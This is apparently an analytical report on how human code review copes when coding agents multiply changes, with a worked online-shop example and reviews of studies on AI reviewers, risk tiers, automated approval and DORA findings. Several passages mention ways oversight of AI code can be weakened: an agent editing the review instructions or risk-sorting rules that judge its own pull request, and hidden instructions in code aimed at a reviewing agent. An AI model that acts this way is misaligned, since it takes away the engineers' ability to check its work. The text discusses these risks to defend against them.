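Suppose five senior engineers at the online shop each set aside two hours a day for review, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Their combined 600 minutes are enough for 30 reviews. If the shop produces 25 changes a day, they can review them all and have 100 minutes left.

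The shop then gives everyone a coding agent, and the number of changes rises to 52 a day. If the engineers still spend 20 minutes on each change, the queue grows by 22 a day. After 20 working days, 440 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait nearly 15 working days for review. If the engineers instead review every change the day it arrives, each gets about 11.5 minutes.

Managers are less likely to notice shorter reviews than a long queue. Developers waiting for approval complain within days, but on GitHub an approval after an 11-minute review looks the same as one after a 20-minute review.

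The calculation also assumes that each change needs only one review. If one change in five comes back with corrections and needs a second review, 25 changes take up all 30 of the day's reviews. Refusing a change therefore gives a busy reviewer another 20 minutes of work later in the week, which approving it would avoid. If every change needed two reviewers, as on Amazon's critical retail systems, the five engineers could handle only 15 changes a day.

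### A company that doubled its output

The rise from 25 to 52 matches the growth at a real company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineering staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 of the company's developers across 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers do not name the company, which sells customer-support software to businesses.

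The average number of pull requests an active developer opened each month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Total pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, because more developers were active. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. At those rates, the shop would have seven or eight reviewers for about 78 changes a day, and each change would get 11.6 minutes, almost the same as with five reviewers and 52 changes.

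The following table applies the study's percentages to every 100 pull requests that the company had in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 |
| With at least one human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a human review that included a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more in total, and the number of pull requests with human comments rose by two-thirds. But the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The extra discussion therefore seems to have come mostly from the additional reviewers. Some reviewers may still have read the changes carefully before approving them without a comment.

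The number of pull requests that no second person reviewed rose ninefold, which is the more serious change for a company that promises a human veto. Towards the end of the study, the company had begun to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than the same author's other changes of similar size. They did not go through more rounds of review, so extra corrections probably don't explain the delay.

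### What the revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change also fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers would have had to reverse more changes if reduced review had let through many obviously broken ones.

The merge rate is a poor measure of subtler faults, because a company that approved everything would have a high merge rate. The revert rate can also mislead when volume grows. Suppose a company reverses 2 of 100 changes one year and 5 of 310 the next. The rate falls from 2% to 1.6%, although customers have encountered two and a half times as many bad changes. In the study, reverts per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

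Engineers can also repair a fault without reversing the change that caused it, and an agent can write the repair quickly. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall. Developers may have finally had time to fix old bugs, or they may have been repairing new AI-written code. The researchers had no data from the company's bug-tracking system that could show which explanation was right.

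The researchers describe their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average, because conditions at the company were unusually favourable. It set no limit on spending for AI tools, encouraged experiments and had many new repositories. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. AI accounted for only part of the doubling. After allowing for company-wide trends, the researchers put the gain from AI at a factor of 1.46 in their main estimate.

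That upper bound applies to the gain in output, not to the strain on reviewers. A company with half as much extra code could put more strain on its reviewers if only two people understand its payments system.

### What practitioners report

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines how software teams describe the problem. Two of the four researchers also worked on the company study. They sampled 1,263 web articles and 1,837 Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026, rather than surveying 3,100 people. An AI model labelled the claims in these sources, then the researchers worked out by hand how the claimed causes and effects fit together.

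A common complaint is that agents write code faster than people can review it. Some writers worry about burnout, because engineers spend less time coding, which many enjoy, and more time reviewing, which many don't. Maintainers of open-source projects describe a flood of poor contributions. Some writers conclude that AI can take over review entirely, while others fear that engineers will stop understanding their own software. If that fear is justified, a company that delegates review to AI now will have fewer people in five years who can use a veto well.

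Agarwal and colleagues conclude that whether agents make software better or worse depends on a team's expertise and how it organizes review. This is plausible, but their evidence is a collection of opinion articles. Early adopters and vendors write a disproportionate share of these, and AI may have written some of them. The articles are useful for identifying problems that a team should look for in its own work, but not for estimating how many teams have a review backlog.

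Their separate analysis of public GitHub projects found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests without human review rose. Incentives may partly explain the difference, since a volunteer maintainer can leave a pull request waiting for weeks, while the company's engineers had a target to meet.

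The public figures also depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's changes if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less under separation of duties, where the developer counts as the author.

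### Thirty thousand merges a day

Few companies have more changes to review than Anthropic, which published *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* on 13 October 2026. According to *Anthropic remplace Git par son système interne Scion*, the company's merges rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September, or one every three seconds around the clock. If each review took 20 minutes, reviewing them all would take 10,000 hours a day, or two hours for each of 5,000 engineers.

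Anthropic replaced Git, the standard tool for storing versions of code, with its own system, Scion. It also moved away from the usual merge queue, because hundreds or even thousands of changes could merge during a single test run. It now concentrates on automated tests run between merge and deployment. @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* adds that Claude quickly repairs the resulting conflicts.

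This moves much of the veto's value from merge to deployment. At merge, a reviewer has to decide before the later tests have run, and the main version may already contain faults that those tests have yet to find. At deployment, a release manager has the test results and can still protect customers by blocking the release, but this holds back every change in it. If a company with 30,000 merges a day deployed every hour, each release would contain about 1,250 changes. Finding a single faulty change by repeatedly testing half of those remaining could take 11 rounds.

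A company that moves its tests to after the merge needs a quick way to remove a single change from a release. Without one, the release manager will be under pressure to let a doubtful change through. The company also needs a rule on who approves an agent's fixes to merge conflicts, which come after the original approval.

Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* quotes Anthropic as writing that the members of the seven-person team behind Scion "still review every change request for the system" but now examine the intent of a change instead of reading every line. This applies only to the team's own system, not to all 30,000 daily merges. The engineers often had to tell Claude "no", for example when it broke a basic constraint of the design or made the system more complicated to guard against hypothetical problems. Someone who knows the system well can refuse such changes without reading all the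 code.

Reviewing intent would not have caught the shop's refund fault, because the intent was correct. A reviewer who reads only for intent should also require a test of what must never happen, such as a large refund without a clerk's approval. The Scion team tested heavily, including with simulations and random inputs. Anthropic calls the result one of the best-tested codebases its engineers have worked on, but the company is judging its own work and sells the tool that wrote the code.

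Another group at Anthropic made changes at high volume and had people approve every one. In August, engineers and Claude spent two weeks making the claude.ai website and desktop app faster. According to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026), they merged more than 3,000 changes, and the company says none caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback. If each review took 20 minutes, 3,000 changes would occupy 50 engineers for two hours a day over ten working days. The article does not give the number of engineers or the time they spent on each approval.

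The work was well suited to quick approval because it could be checked with a single number, which is harder to do for something like a refund rule. Claude could count the processor instructions a piece of code used, and on one heavily used piece, an automated check then rejected any change that raised the count. The team also put risky changes behind feature flags and released the riskiest to employees first.

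### Matching changes to reviewers

The shop could add reviewers to handle its 52 daily changes. Nine engineers with two hours each can do 54 reviews, but if one is ill, capacity drops to 48 and four changes have to wait, so ten would be safer. The five extra engineers would together give up ten hours a day that they now spend on design, repairs and training colleagues, and the shop may not have five more people who know its payments code. It could instead ask the original five to review for almost three and a half hours a day, but they would probably be less attentive by the end.

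Smaller changes are easier to check but can take more time to review in total. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes on a change: 8 understanding its purpose and the surrounding code, and 12 reading the change itself. If the author splits the change into two equal parts and the reviewer has to spend the 8 minutes again for the second part, the two reviews take 28 minutes in total. The shop should split changes to help reviewers find faults, but it should not expect to need fewer reviewers as a result.

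AI review can help before a person looks at a change. Anthropic uses an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed changes. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic found the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. That makes it a worthwhile extra check, though it would have missed the rest. It also doesn't necessarily make human review faster, since experts saved no time in the controlled study of AI-written reviews.

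A limit on open changes keeps the queue short without adding reviewers. If the shop allows 60 pull requests awaiting review and its engineers finish 30 a day, a change waits about two working days. At the limit, authors have to help finish existing work before opening anything new. Some will combine two changes into one pull request to stay under the limit, so the shop should also watch the size of changes. It should reserve a few places for urgent repairs.

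The shop could also have its agents produce fewer changes, even if that leaves some agents idle. Customers gain nothing from 22 changes a day that wait in a queue, and the older ones need rework as the main version moves on. The main obstacle may be a target for merged pull requests, like the one at the company in the study, because an engineer who holds back a change to spare the reviewers scores lower.

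More capacity may not end the backlog either. Anthropic describes the demand for merging code as practically infinite and says that each bottleneck it removes immediately leads to more code. Its *Running an AI-native engineering org* reports that verification, code review and security have replaced writing code as the bottlenecks on the team that makes Claude Code. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that code pushes on its platform rose 50% in a year, and warns that speeding up only source control moves the delay to later steps. GitLab sells tools for those later steps, but its warning fits Anthropic's experience.

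For its payments code, the shop should therefore decide how long a proper review takes and accept only as many changes as its reviewers can handle at that pace. It can also ask whether a person needs to review every change to the help pages and other low-risk code.

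## Which changes can go through without a person?

If the online shop stopped requiring reviews for spelling corrections on its help pages, its senior engineers would have more time to review the payments code. But an edit that changes "refunds within 30 days" to "refunds within 13 days" also looks like a small text correction, and customers will act on the number they read. The shop needs to sort changes by the harm they could do rather than by their size.

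### What makes a change risky

The harm a faulty change can do depends partly on its blast radius, meaning how many people and services it affects. A typo on a help page affects the people who read it, whereas a wrong value in a settings file that every service reads can take down an entire online shop. A fault that reaches only ten customers can still be serious if the shop can't undo it. A change to code that handles addresses or card numbers may expose them. Some changes also affect decisions that a regulator expects a person to take part in, such as approving a loan.

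Test coverage, the share of the code that automated tests run, affects how likely the team is to notice a fault before release. Coverage is easy to overrate, because the agent's tests could have run every line of the refund rule and still missed the split refunds.

A company shouldn't average these factors, because a database change can be small, well tested and limited to one table, and still permanently delete every customer's order history.

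### Three levels of oversight

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes a scheme for banks and other regulated companies. The scheme sorts each task by regulatory impact, closeness to customers, reversibility and data sensitivity. These criteria don't include test coverage, and they reflect blast radius only through closeness to customers.

| Level | What the agent does alone | What a person does | Evidence of the human decision |
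|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Writes the code once a person has approved the approach | Approves the approach, then the deployment | Name, times, reasons, edits and a signed authorization |
| Human over the loop | Writes and tests the code | Approves the deployment | Name and a signed authorization |
| Automated with monitoring | Writes, tests and deploys the code | Steps in if monitoring finds a problem | None |

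All three levels also require a record of the classification, a trace of the agent's work, test results, security scans and monitoring data.

Kang calls a function strategic if a regulator expects human involvement in it. The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy, the main model for the scheme, lists credit approval, account opening, and the approval of deposits, withdrawals and transfers. The classifier asks these questions in order and stops at the first one that settles the level:

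1. Does the change affect a strategic function? If so, it needs a human in the loop.
2. Does it directly affect a system that customers use? If so, it needs a human over the loop.
3. Does it indirectly support such a system, and either involve personal data or resist reversal? If so, it also needs a human over the loop.
4. Is the classifier too unsure of its answers? If so, the change needs a human in the loop.
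5. Is the code connected to a strategic function? A direct connection requires a human in the loop, and a more distant one a human over the loop.
6. Any remaining change is automated.

Kang claims that a higher risk on any of the four dimensions never leads to less oversight, and that uncertainty leads to more. The order of the questions makes both claims false. Suppose an internal report feeds directly into credit approval. The classifier reaches question 5 and requires a human in the loop. If the bank also shows the report to customers, the classifier stops at question 2 and requires only approval of the deployment. A customer-facing change also never reaches question 4, which covers uncertainty, so uncertainty can't increase its oversight. Asking about uncertainty and direct connections before question 2 would fix both problems.

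The list has another gap at the bottom. A change that permanently deletes employees' bank details from an internal system could pass all five questions and go through automatically, because the scheme covers reversibility and personal data only for systems that support customers.

The evaluation is a calculation and uses no data from a company that has adopted the scheme. Kang estimates that the scheme would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of agents working without oversight. The central estimate of 91% assumes that 70% of tasks are automated and run at 98% of full speed, 20% need one approval and run at 85%, and 10% need both approvals and run at 55%. An online shop might automate fewer tasks because customers use more of its code directly. If 20% of its tasks were automated, 60% needed one approval and 20% needed both, the same speeds would give 82%. The model doesn't cover how many faults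 each level would catch.

Kang also matches the scheme to all 17 applicable requirements in the Thai policy, but no regulator has checked this, and a review by five to eight practitioners is still pending.

### Four changes at the shop

Taken literally, the scheme puts four very different changes on the same level.

| Change | Why Kang's rules stop there | Kang's level | A better level for the shop |
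|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on a help page | Customers use the page directly | Human over the loop | Automated |
| Update the invoice package | It supports customers' orders and handles personal data | Human over the loop | Human over the loop |
| Change how customers log in | Customers use the login directly | Human over the loop | Human in the loop |
| Convert stored payments from euros to cents | It supports customers' orders and is hard to reverse | Human over the loop | Human in the loop |

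The shop can correct most of this with its own list of strategic functions, since Kang intends each industry to supply one. If the list includes login, payouts and irreversible changes to stored data, the login change and the database migration move up a level. The spelling correction needs an exception for help-page text, but that exception should not cover pages with prices, deadlines or legal terms.

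The dependency update belongs in the middle. A new version of the invoice package may fix a vulnerability, so a long delay is risky, but the update also brings in code that nobody at the shop wrote. A person can read the release notes and check a few invoices before deployment.

A person should see the migration plan before the agent writes anything, because the choice of method determines how much the shop can undo. The agent could overwrite the old amounts in one step, or it could add a second column in cents, keep both up to date for a month, and delete the old one later. With the second method, only the deletion is irreversible, and the shop can make it a separate change with its own approval.

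### Who sets the class

A change's author and the author's agent shouldn't set its class, for the same reasons that they shouldn't have the final say on a scan's findings. The platform can detect which files a pull request changes, regardless of who wrote it or how they describe it.

Rules can require human review based on which files a change affects. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the examples of having the data team review every change to .sql files, which contain database commands, and requiring two security reviews for changes to files that control login.

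The rules that sort changes by risk also need protection. According to its post *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*, one company lets an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes but treats any change to the sorting script as high-risk, so an agent can't relax the criteria without approval from a person other than the author.

AI reviewers also follow instructions that someone can edit. *GitHub Copilot code review*, from the competing vendor Qodo, points out that Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review. An agent could change the code and the instructions in one pull request, and Copilot would apply the new instructions. The shop should require a person's approval for changes to the instruction files too.

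Rules based on which files a change touches still miss changes that affect other parts of the system. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken its login. Anthropic's AI reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it alone.

A risk model may help with such cases. Meta's RADAR system uses one to predict how likely each change is to cause an incident, and lets low-risk changes merge automatically if they pass further checks. According to *RADAR at Meta* (2026), an outside summary, moving the threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile of predicted risk raised the share of automated changes to 60.31%. But a percentile only ranks changes against each other, so if agents made every change riskier and Meta updated the ranking, half of the changes would still fall below the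 50th percentile.

The shop could combine both methods by using its file rules to set a minimum level and letting a model raise it. A model that could also lower the level would bring back the problem of an AI system deciding how much oversight AI-written code needs.

### When the class is too low

If the shop's rules misclassify a login change as help-page text, no person reads it before it merges. Tests and scans may still catch a fault, but if they don't, customers will find it. The records will look complete because the automated level doesn't require a reviewer's name.

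Such mistakes are hard to find by sampling. Suppose 30 of the shop's 52 daily changes go through without a person, or 600 in 20 working days, and 1% of them belonged on a higher level. If an engineer later checks a random 5% of the 600, the chance of finding at least one of the six is about 27%. The engineer would do better to concentrate on changes to shared settings and to files that no rule mentions. After any incident, the team should also check whether the change that caused it was on the right level.

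Kang's scheme moves a type of change to a higher level immediately after a security incident, an anomaly in monitoring or a new connection to a strategic function. To move a type to a lower level, a company needs at least 20 clean deployments in a row, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and the agreement of its compliance staff.

Twenty clean deployments are weak evidence that a type of change is safe. A type that causes an incident once in 20 deployments on average still has a 36% chance of completing 20 without an incident. The company would need 59 clean deployments to bring that chance below 5%. The low rejection rate is no better as a safeguard, because reviewers who approve everything also have a low rejection rate.

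### Approvals from GitHub's AI reviewer

Since 1 September 2026, companies have been able to let Copilot code review submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is in public preview and is off by default. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organization or a single repository, and restrict it to certain file paths. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it can do with a person's.

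Copilot now also includes in every review an opinion on whether the pull request is ready to approve. That opinion alone doesn't count towards the required number of approvals.

If a repository requires two approvals and Copilot supplies one, only one person has to approve the change. If it requires one approval, Copilot can supply it and no person has to approve. The shop could require one approval for every change to its website's repository, let Copilot approve only changes to the help-page text, and use the required reviewer rule to make two security engineers approve changes to the login files. A change to a file that nobody thought to list would still need a person's approval, because Copilot couldn't approve it.

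Dependency updates shouldn't be on Copilot's list of paths. Qodo reports that Copilot's review excludes the files that manage dependencies, so its approval would be poor evidence that the new version is safe.

### Anthropic's reviewer and approver

Anthropic started with a stricter division of labour between agents and people. Its Code Review product, introduced in March 2026, uses several agents to look for different kinds of bugs and others to verify the findings. It then posts comments, but Anthropic described approval as "still a human call". After Anthropic began using the product internally, the share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.

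Code Review doesn't block anything by itself either. According to its documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, the check always ends as neutral, even if the review finds a serious problem, fails or runs out of time. A team can write its own gate that reads the number of serious findings, but that gate has to treat a missing review as a failure.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic added an agent that can approve code changes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three agents. Code Review still comments on changes, PR Steward fixes failed checks and merge conflicts, and Claude Approvals approves changes that a team's written policy allows. PR Steward and Claude Approvals are in beta. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that a change can merge without any person touching it if GitHub's automatic merging is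 on and the team's policy is permissive.

Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises most customers to begin in an observe-only mode. The shop could use that mode for a month and study every change that Claude would have approved but a person refused. Those disagreements would be more useful than the overall rate of agreement, because routine changes would dominate that rate.

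Anthropic's Claude Code team already uses a classifier to decide whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). Changes to some file paths always need a person. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, "who can be the author". If the author is the only person involved, the merge would not satisfy separation of duties.

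The team tracks reverts and incidents to check that saving review time isn't harming customers. From June to September, its merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had doubled and the share had fallen by 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes than before. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures, and they come from a process with many other safeguards, including gradual releases and features the team can switch off.

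### The case for ending human code review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) goes much further than either vendor. Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that agents can already do everything companies want from code review, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge of the code. He considers human review of agent-written code a dead end. In his view, reviewers approve code because it looks right and passes its tests, which gives only an illusion of assurance, and they can't keep up with the volume. He also argues that review, which takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organizations, is no longer worth that time for most changes.

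Under his proposal, an independent agent would review each change and call in a person if it was uncertain or the risk crossed a set threshold. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code that a named person must answer for.

Monperrus is probably right that many human approvals provide little assurance, but that doesn't mean agents review changes well. He reports no new experiment. Much of his evidence is about how well agents fix software problems that someone has already described, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported.

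His claims about cost also go too far. He calls agents' reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic's reviews take 20 minutes on average, and MuleSoft repeats its AI checks in trials because the answers vary. Anthropic's typically cost $15 to $25 each, and a 20-minute review by an engineer who costs $75 an hour also comes to $25. The practical advantage of agents is that they can review all 52 of the shop's daily changes at once.

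#### Shared blind spots

A reviewing agent may overlook the same kinds of flaws that a coding agent tends to write, especially if both use the same model. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and proposes requiring several agents built on different models to agree before a change goes through, using specialized models for security, and training reviewing agents to report uncertainty.

Using several models helps, but less than their number suggests. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the weakest of eight AI reviewers found 33% of the 265 flaws. If all eight had been that weak and their misses had been unrelated, together they would have missed about 11 flaws, but they actually missed 23. Some flaws are evidently hard for all of these models to find, and may be hard for people to find too.

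Monperrus also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions for a reviewing agent in a comment or other text in the code. No defence fully solves this, and adding more agents that read the same text may not help.

#### Accountability

Companies and courts expect a person to be responsible for a decision. Monperrus replies that a company can govern an agent's review like any other automated check and send uncertain or high-risk changes to a person. He argues that ethical scrutiny belongs in setting requirements and monitoring the released software, not in reviewing individual changes.

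Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, concedes that reading code was never foolproof and sees no inherent barrier to a fully automated process that makes fewer errors than people do. But such a process would still make some errors, and he expects a court to hold the person who signed off the release responsible for them, even if an AI system wrote the faulty code.

This means somebody has to answer for the changes that nobody reads, but it doesn't require a person to read every line. At the shop, the person who approved the rule letting help-page text through could answer for those changes.

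#### Intent that the tests don't capture

Monperrus makes one especially large exception. He would still involve people in changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". The refund change is one of these, because nobody told the agent that the limit applied to the whole order.

Nobody knew the requirement was missing. The agent wasn't uncertain, so it had no reason to call a person, and a reviewing agent given the same request would have had none either. A company can't send changes to people because of a gap it hasn't noticed, but it can require a person to review every change to a system where unwritten rules are common and mistakes are expensive. This is another argument for sorting changes by system.

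Monperrus comes closest to answering this when he argues that design documents and separate design reviews protect a system's long-term structure better than comments on individual changes. The same approach could work for business rules if the team writes them down before the agent starts. But people often discover an unwritten rule only when they see a change that breaks it.

Practitioners haven't settled the matter. Agarwal and colleagues found contradictory claims about whether fully automated review makes code better or worse.

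### Control without reading the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a project in which human code review was never possible. A woman without formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a system for a healthcare practice that handled scheduling and payroll and supported note-taking. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and studied six months of project records.

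She controlled the agents' goals and what reached users. She described each feature and approved the approach before an agent wrote the code. A separate agent, which hadn't seen the first one's conversation, reviewed it. She then tried the result on a private copy of the system and decided whether to release it. She also approved the lessons that agents carried into later sessions. File permissions and the design of the system kept the agents away from live data, so this protection didn't depend on her noticing a problem.

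This worked well for things she could see, such as a page or a booking. It worked less well for backups and audits, where she had to rely on other software to tell her whether they had succeeded:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps of a backup had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- One audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks disappeared and 88 of the others passed, such a report would show 98% instead of 88%.
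- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the system.

She responded by having faults recreated on purpose and confirming that the right check failed. When the researchers compared the project's checks with four outside lists of security requirements and common weaknesses, the checks covered 69 of 84 items.

The study follows one person and one system, and it doesn't show that the system was secure or had fewer faults than human-reviewed code. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same faults. The study's account of how automated checks fail is more useful to other companies than its coverage figure, because companies with far more experienced engineers could make the same mistakes.

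Before the shop lets a change through on an automated check, it should know whether the check tests the actual outcome, whether it ran, and what happens if the result is missing. It should also limit the damage a wrong result could do. For the database migration, the release manager should see the payments restored from the backup on a test system, not just a message that the backup job finished, before the agent deletes the old column.

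## What gives the holder of a veto the power to use it?

Suppose the online shop's release manager finds that some payments are missing from the restored backup and refuses to let the agent delete the old column. The head of delivery wants the migration finished this week, so he starts the deployment again and asks another listed approver to approve it. GitHub requires only one approval, so the deletion goes ahead despite the release manager's refusal, even though every setting worked as designed.

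### Authority and appeal

The shop could prevent this with a rule that only the person who refused a change, or someone named to hear appeals, can release it. The rule also has to cover less direct ways of overruling a reviewer. A delivery manager who can't dismiss Lena Fischer's objection might remove her as an owner of the refund code, or give the review to someone more likely to approve the change. The shop should not change the list of reviewers while an objection is open. Press reports on Amazon's 90-day reset gave the number of reviewers, but not who could overrule them.

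Fischer will sometimes be wrong, and if nobody can challenge her, colleagues will look for ways around her, such as moving code into files she doesn't own. An appeal gives them a legitimate way to disagree. The engineer who wants the change writes down why it can't wait, and Fischer writes down what could go wrong and what would satisfy her. The head of payments, who answers for any losses, decides within one working day, and the change stays blocked until then. The decision and its reasons go into the same record as the approvals.

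If the head of payments overrules Fischer, Fischer shouldn't have to click "Approve". Otherwise, the record would show her agreeing to a change she opposed, and she would be the first person blamed if it failed.

Some disagreements don't need an appeal. If Fischer thinks the new code pays split refunds and the author disagrees, they can run a test.

### Time, knowledge and evidence

Fischer also needs review time that isn't committed to other projects. Without it, she may open the refund change at six in the evening and approve it after reading one file out of four. In a 2026 survey by the software company Atlassian, half of the developers spent at least four hours a week managing AI output, according to ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*. IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian* puts the share at 57% among the 405 technology leaders in the survey. These figures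 are self-reported, but a manager who leaves no time for this work in Fischer's week is in effect asking her to skip some of it. The shop should reduce her other commitments by the two hours a day she needs for review.

A reviewer who has enough time can still miss a fault because they don't know enough about the system. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that the accounting software also uses the refund limit may approve a change to it that works correctly for customers but causes errors in the accounts.

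Knowledge doesn't help Fischer much either if she can't see the evidence. If she can read the code but has no login for the test system, she can't try a split refund herself and has to trust the agent's tests. The shop has good reasons to keep customers' data from most engineers, so it could give reviewers a copy of past orders without names or addresses. Reviewers also need the original request and the agent's session log, because a wrong instruction may be easier to spot there than in the code.

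### The price of saying no

Everyone can see the delay when Fischer refuses a change. Her refusal appears next to her name in Friday's status report, but the wrong refunds it prevented aren't recorded anywhere. If her manager brings up the delays in her annual review, she will probably approve more changes next year.

In Atlassian's survey, 60% of developers said their organization treats AI use as a sign of productivity, and 41% said they sometimes use AI more than necessary because they feel it is expected. The survey didn't cover refusals, but a company that rewards AI use is unlikely to reward someone for blocking AI-generated changes.

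The person whose deadline depends on a change should not assess the reviewer who refused it. The shop also has to accept reasonable refusals that turn out to be mistaken, though it can still criticize a reviewer who repeatedly blocks changes without giving a reason.

### What DORA found about approval boards

Companies often respond to a bad outage by asking people higher up to approve changes. Google's DORA programme (originally DevOps Research and Assessment) has found little evidence that this helps.

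In DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), a survey of people who work in or closely with technology teams, respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside body, either a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that reviews proposed changes). DORA grouped respondents by how often they deployed, how long a change took, how quickly they restored service after a failure and what share of their changes failed. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower share of failed changes.

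DORA's explanation is that approvals slow releases, so companies release more changes at once, and large releases are riskier. The researchers report that their data supported this. If the shop had a board that met every Tuesday, it would have 260 changes to review at each meeting, at the current rate of 52 per working day. In a one-hour meeting, the board could spend about 14 seconds on each change.

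The survey can't establish that boards cause these problems. DORA surveyed people only once, so the data can't show which came first, and a company may well have set up a board because its changes kept failing. DORA found its respondents through email lists, social media and personal contacts, so they probably knew DevOps already and may have shared the DevOps dislike of boards. The statistical link between approvals and delivery performance also met a weaker standard than most of the survey's other links.

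One sentence in the report reads as if earlier research had linked heavy approval processes to *fewer* failures. This is probably a mistake, because Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes a 2018 book about the same research programme, and the book reports no correlation.

*Implementing technology change*, by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, gives better evidence on what boards do. It examines more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some refused none all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Boards may still have prevented some failures, because major changes are harder, and engineers may have withdrawn weak proposals before the meeting. But a board that refuses nothing in a year shows little sign of using its veto.

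The FCA also found fewer incidents at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to read DORA's result as a case against rules in general. In DORA's survey, respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group.

### A board is not a reviewer

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends review by colleagues during development, with automated tests, and notes that this can satisfy separation of duties. Fischer is senior and can hold up a release, but her review differs from the heavyweight process that DORA warns against because she knows the refund code, sees the change while its author is still working on it, and can suggest a correction the same morning. A board sees a ticket headed "Raise refund limit to €100" only when the work is finished.

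In Strategize Your Career's *Scaling Software Engineering with AI*, an Amazon engineer describes joining the team at Ring, Amazon's home-security business, when every production release needed a handwritten checklist and approval from several leaders. The engineer thinks this process gave a false sense of security. The team later automated its tests, gradual releases and rollbacks, and kept human review of pull requests. The account gives no failure rates, but it shows that a company can stop requiring approval from distant leaders and still keep a human veto.

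An engineer from outside the author's team falls somewhere in between. The maintainer of accounting software that depends on the refund code may see a problem that Fischer's whole team would miss. DORA's comparison doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effects of late approval or missing knowledge, so it is no reason to exclude this person. The shop should involve them in the pull request rather than in a weekly meeting.

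DORA still considers boards useful for business decisions that weigh time to market against risk, and an appeal against a veto can be such a decision.

### DORA on AI-assisted work

DORA's advice on approvals still cites the 2019 survey, which predates coding agents. DORA's later reports cover the conditions reviewers now work in. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and over 100 hours of qualitative data. It describes AI as an amplifier of the strengths of good organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones.

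According to RedMonk (2025), people who used AI more reported higher throughput, the reverse of the previous year's result, but AI use was still associated with less stable releases. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the change was "not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement". These findings are again correlations from a survey.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking generated code. It warns that testing and change approval have to scale with the extra volume, or code can pile up waiting for a manual security review, for example. The report is a guide to estimating financial returns, published by a company that sells AI tools, and it calls its calculations "a high-uncertainty estimate", according to InfoQ (2026). It includes no new test of who should approve changes,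 but a board that had trouble judging 25 changes a day is unlikely to do better with 52.

### Error budgets
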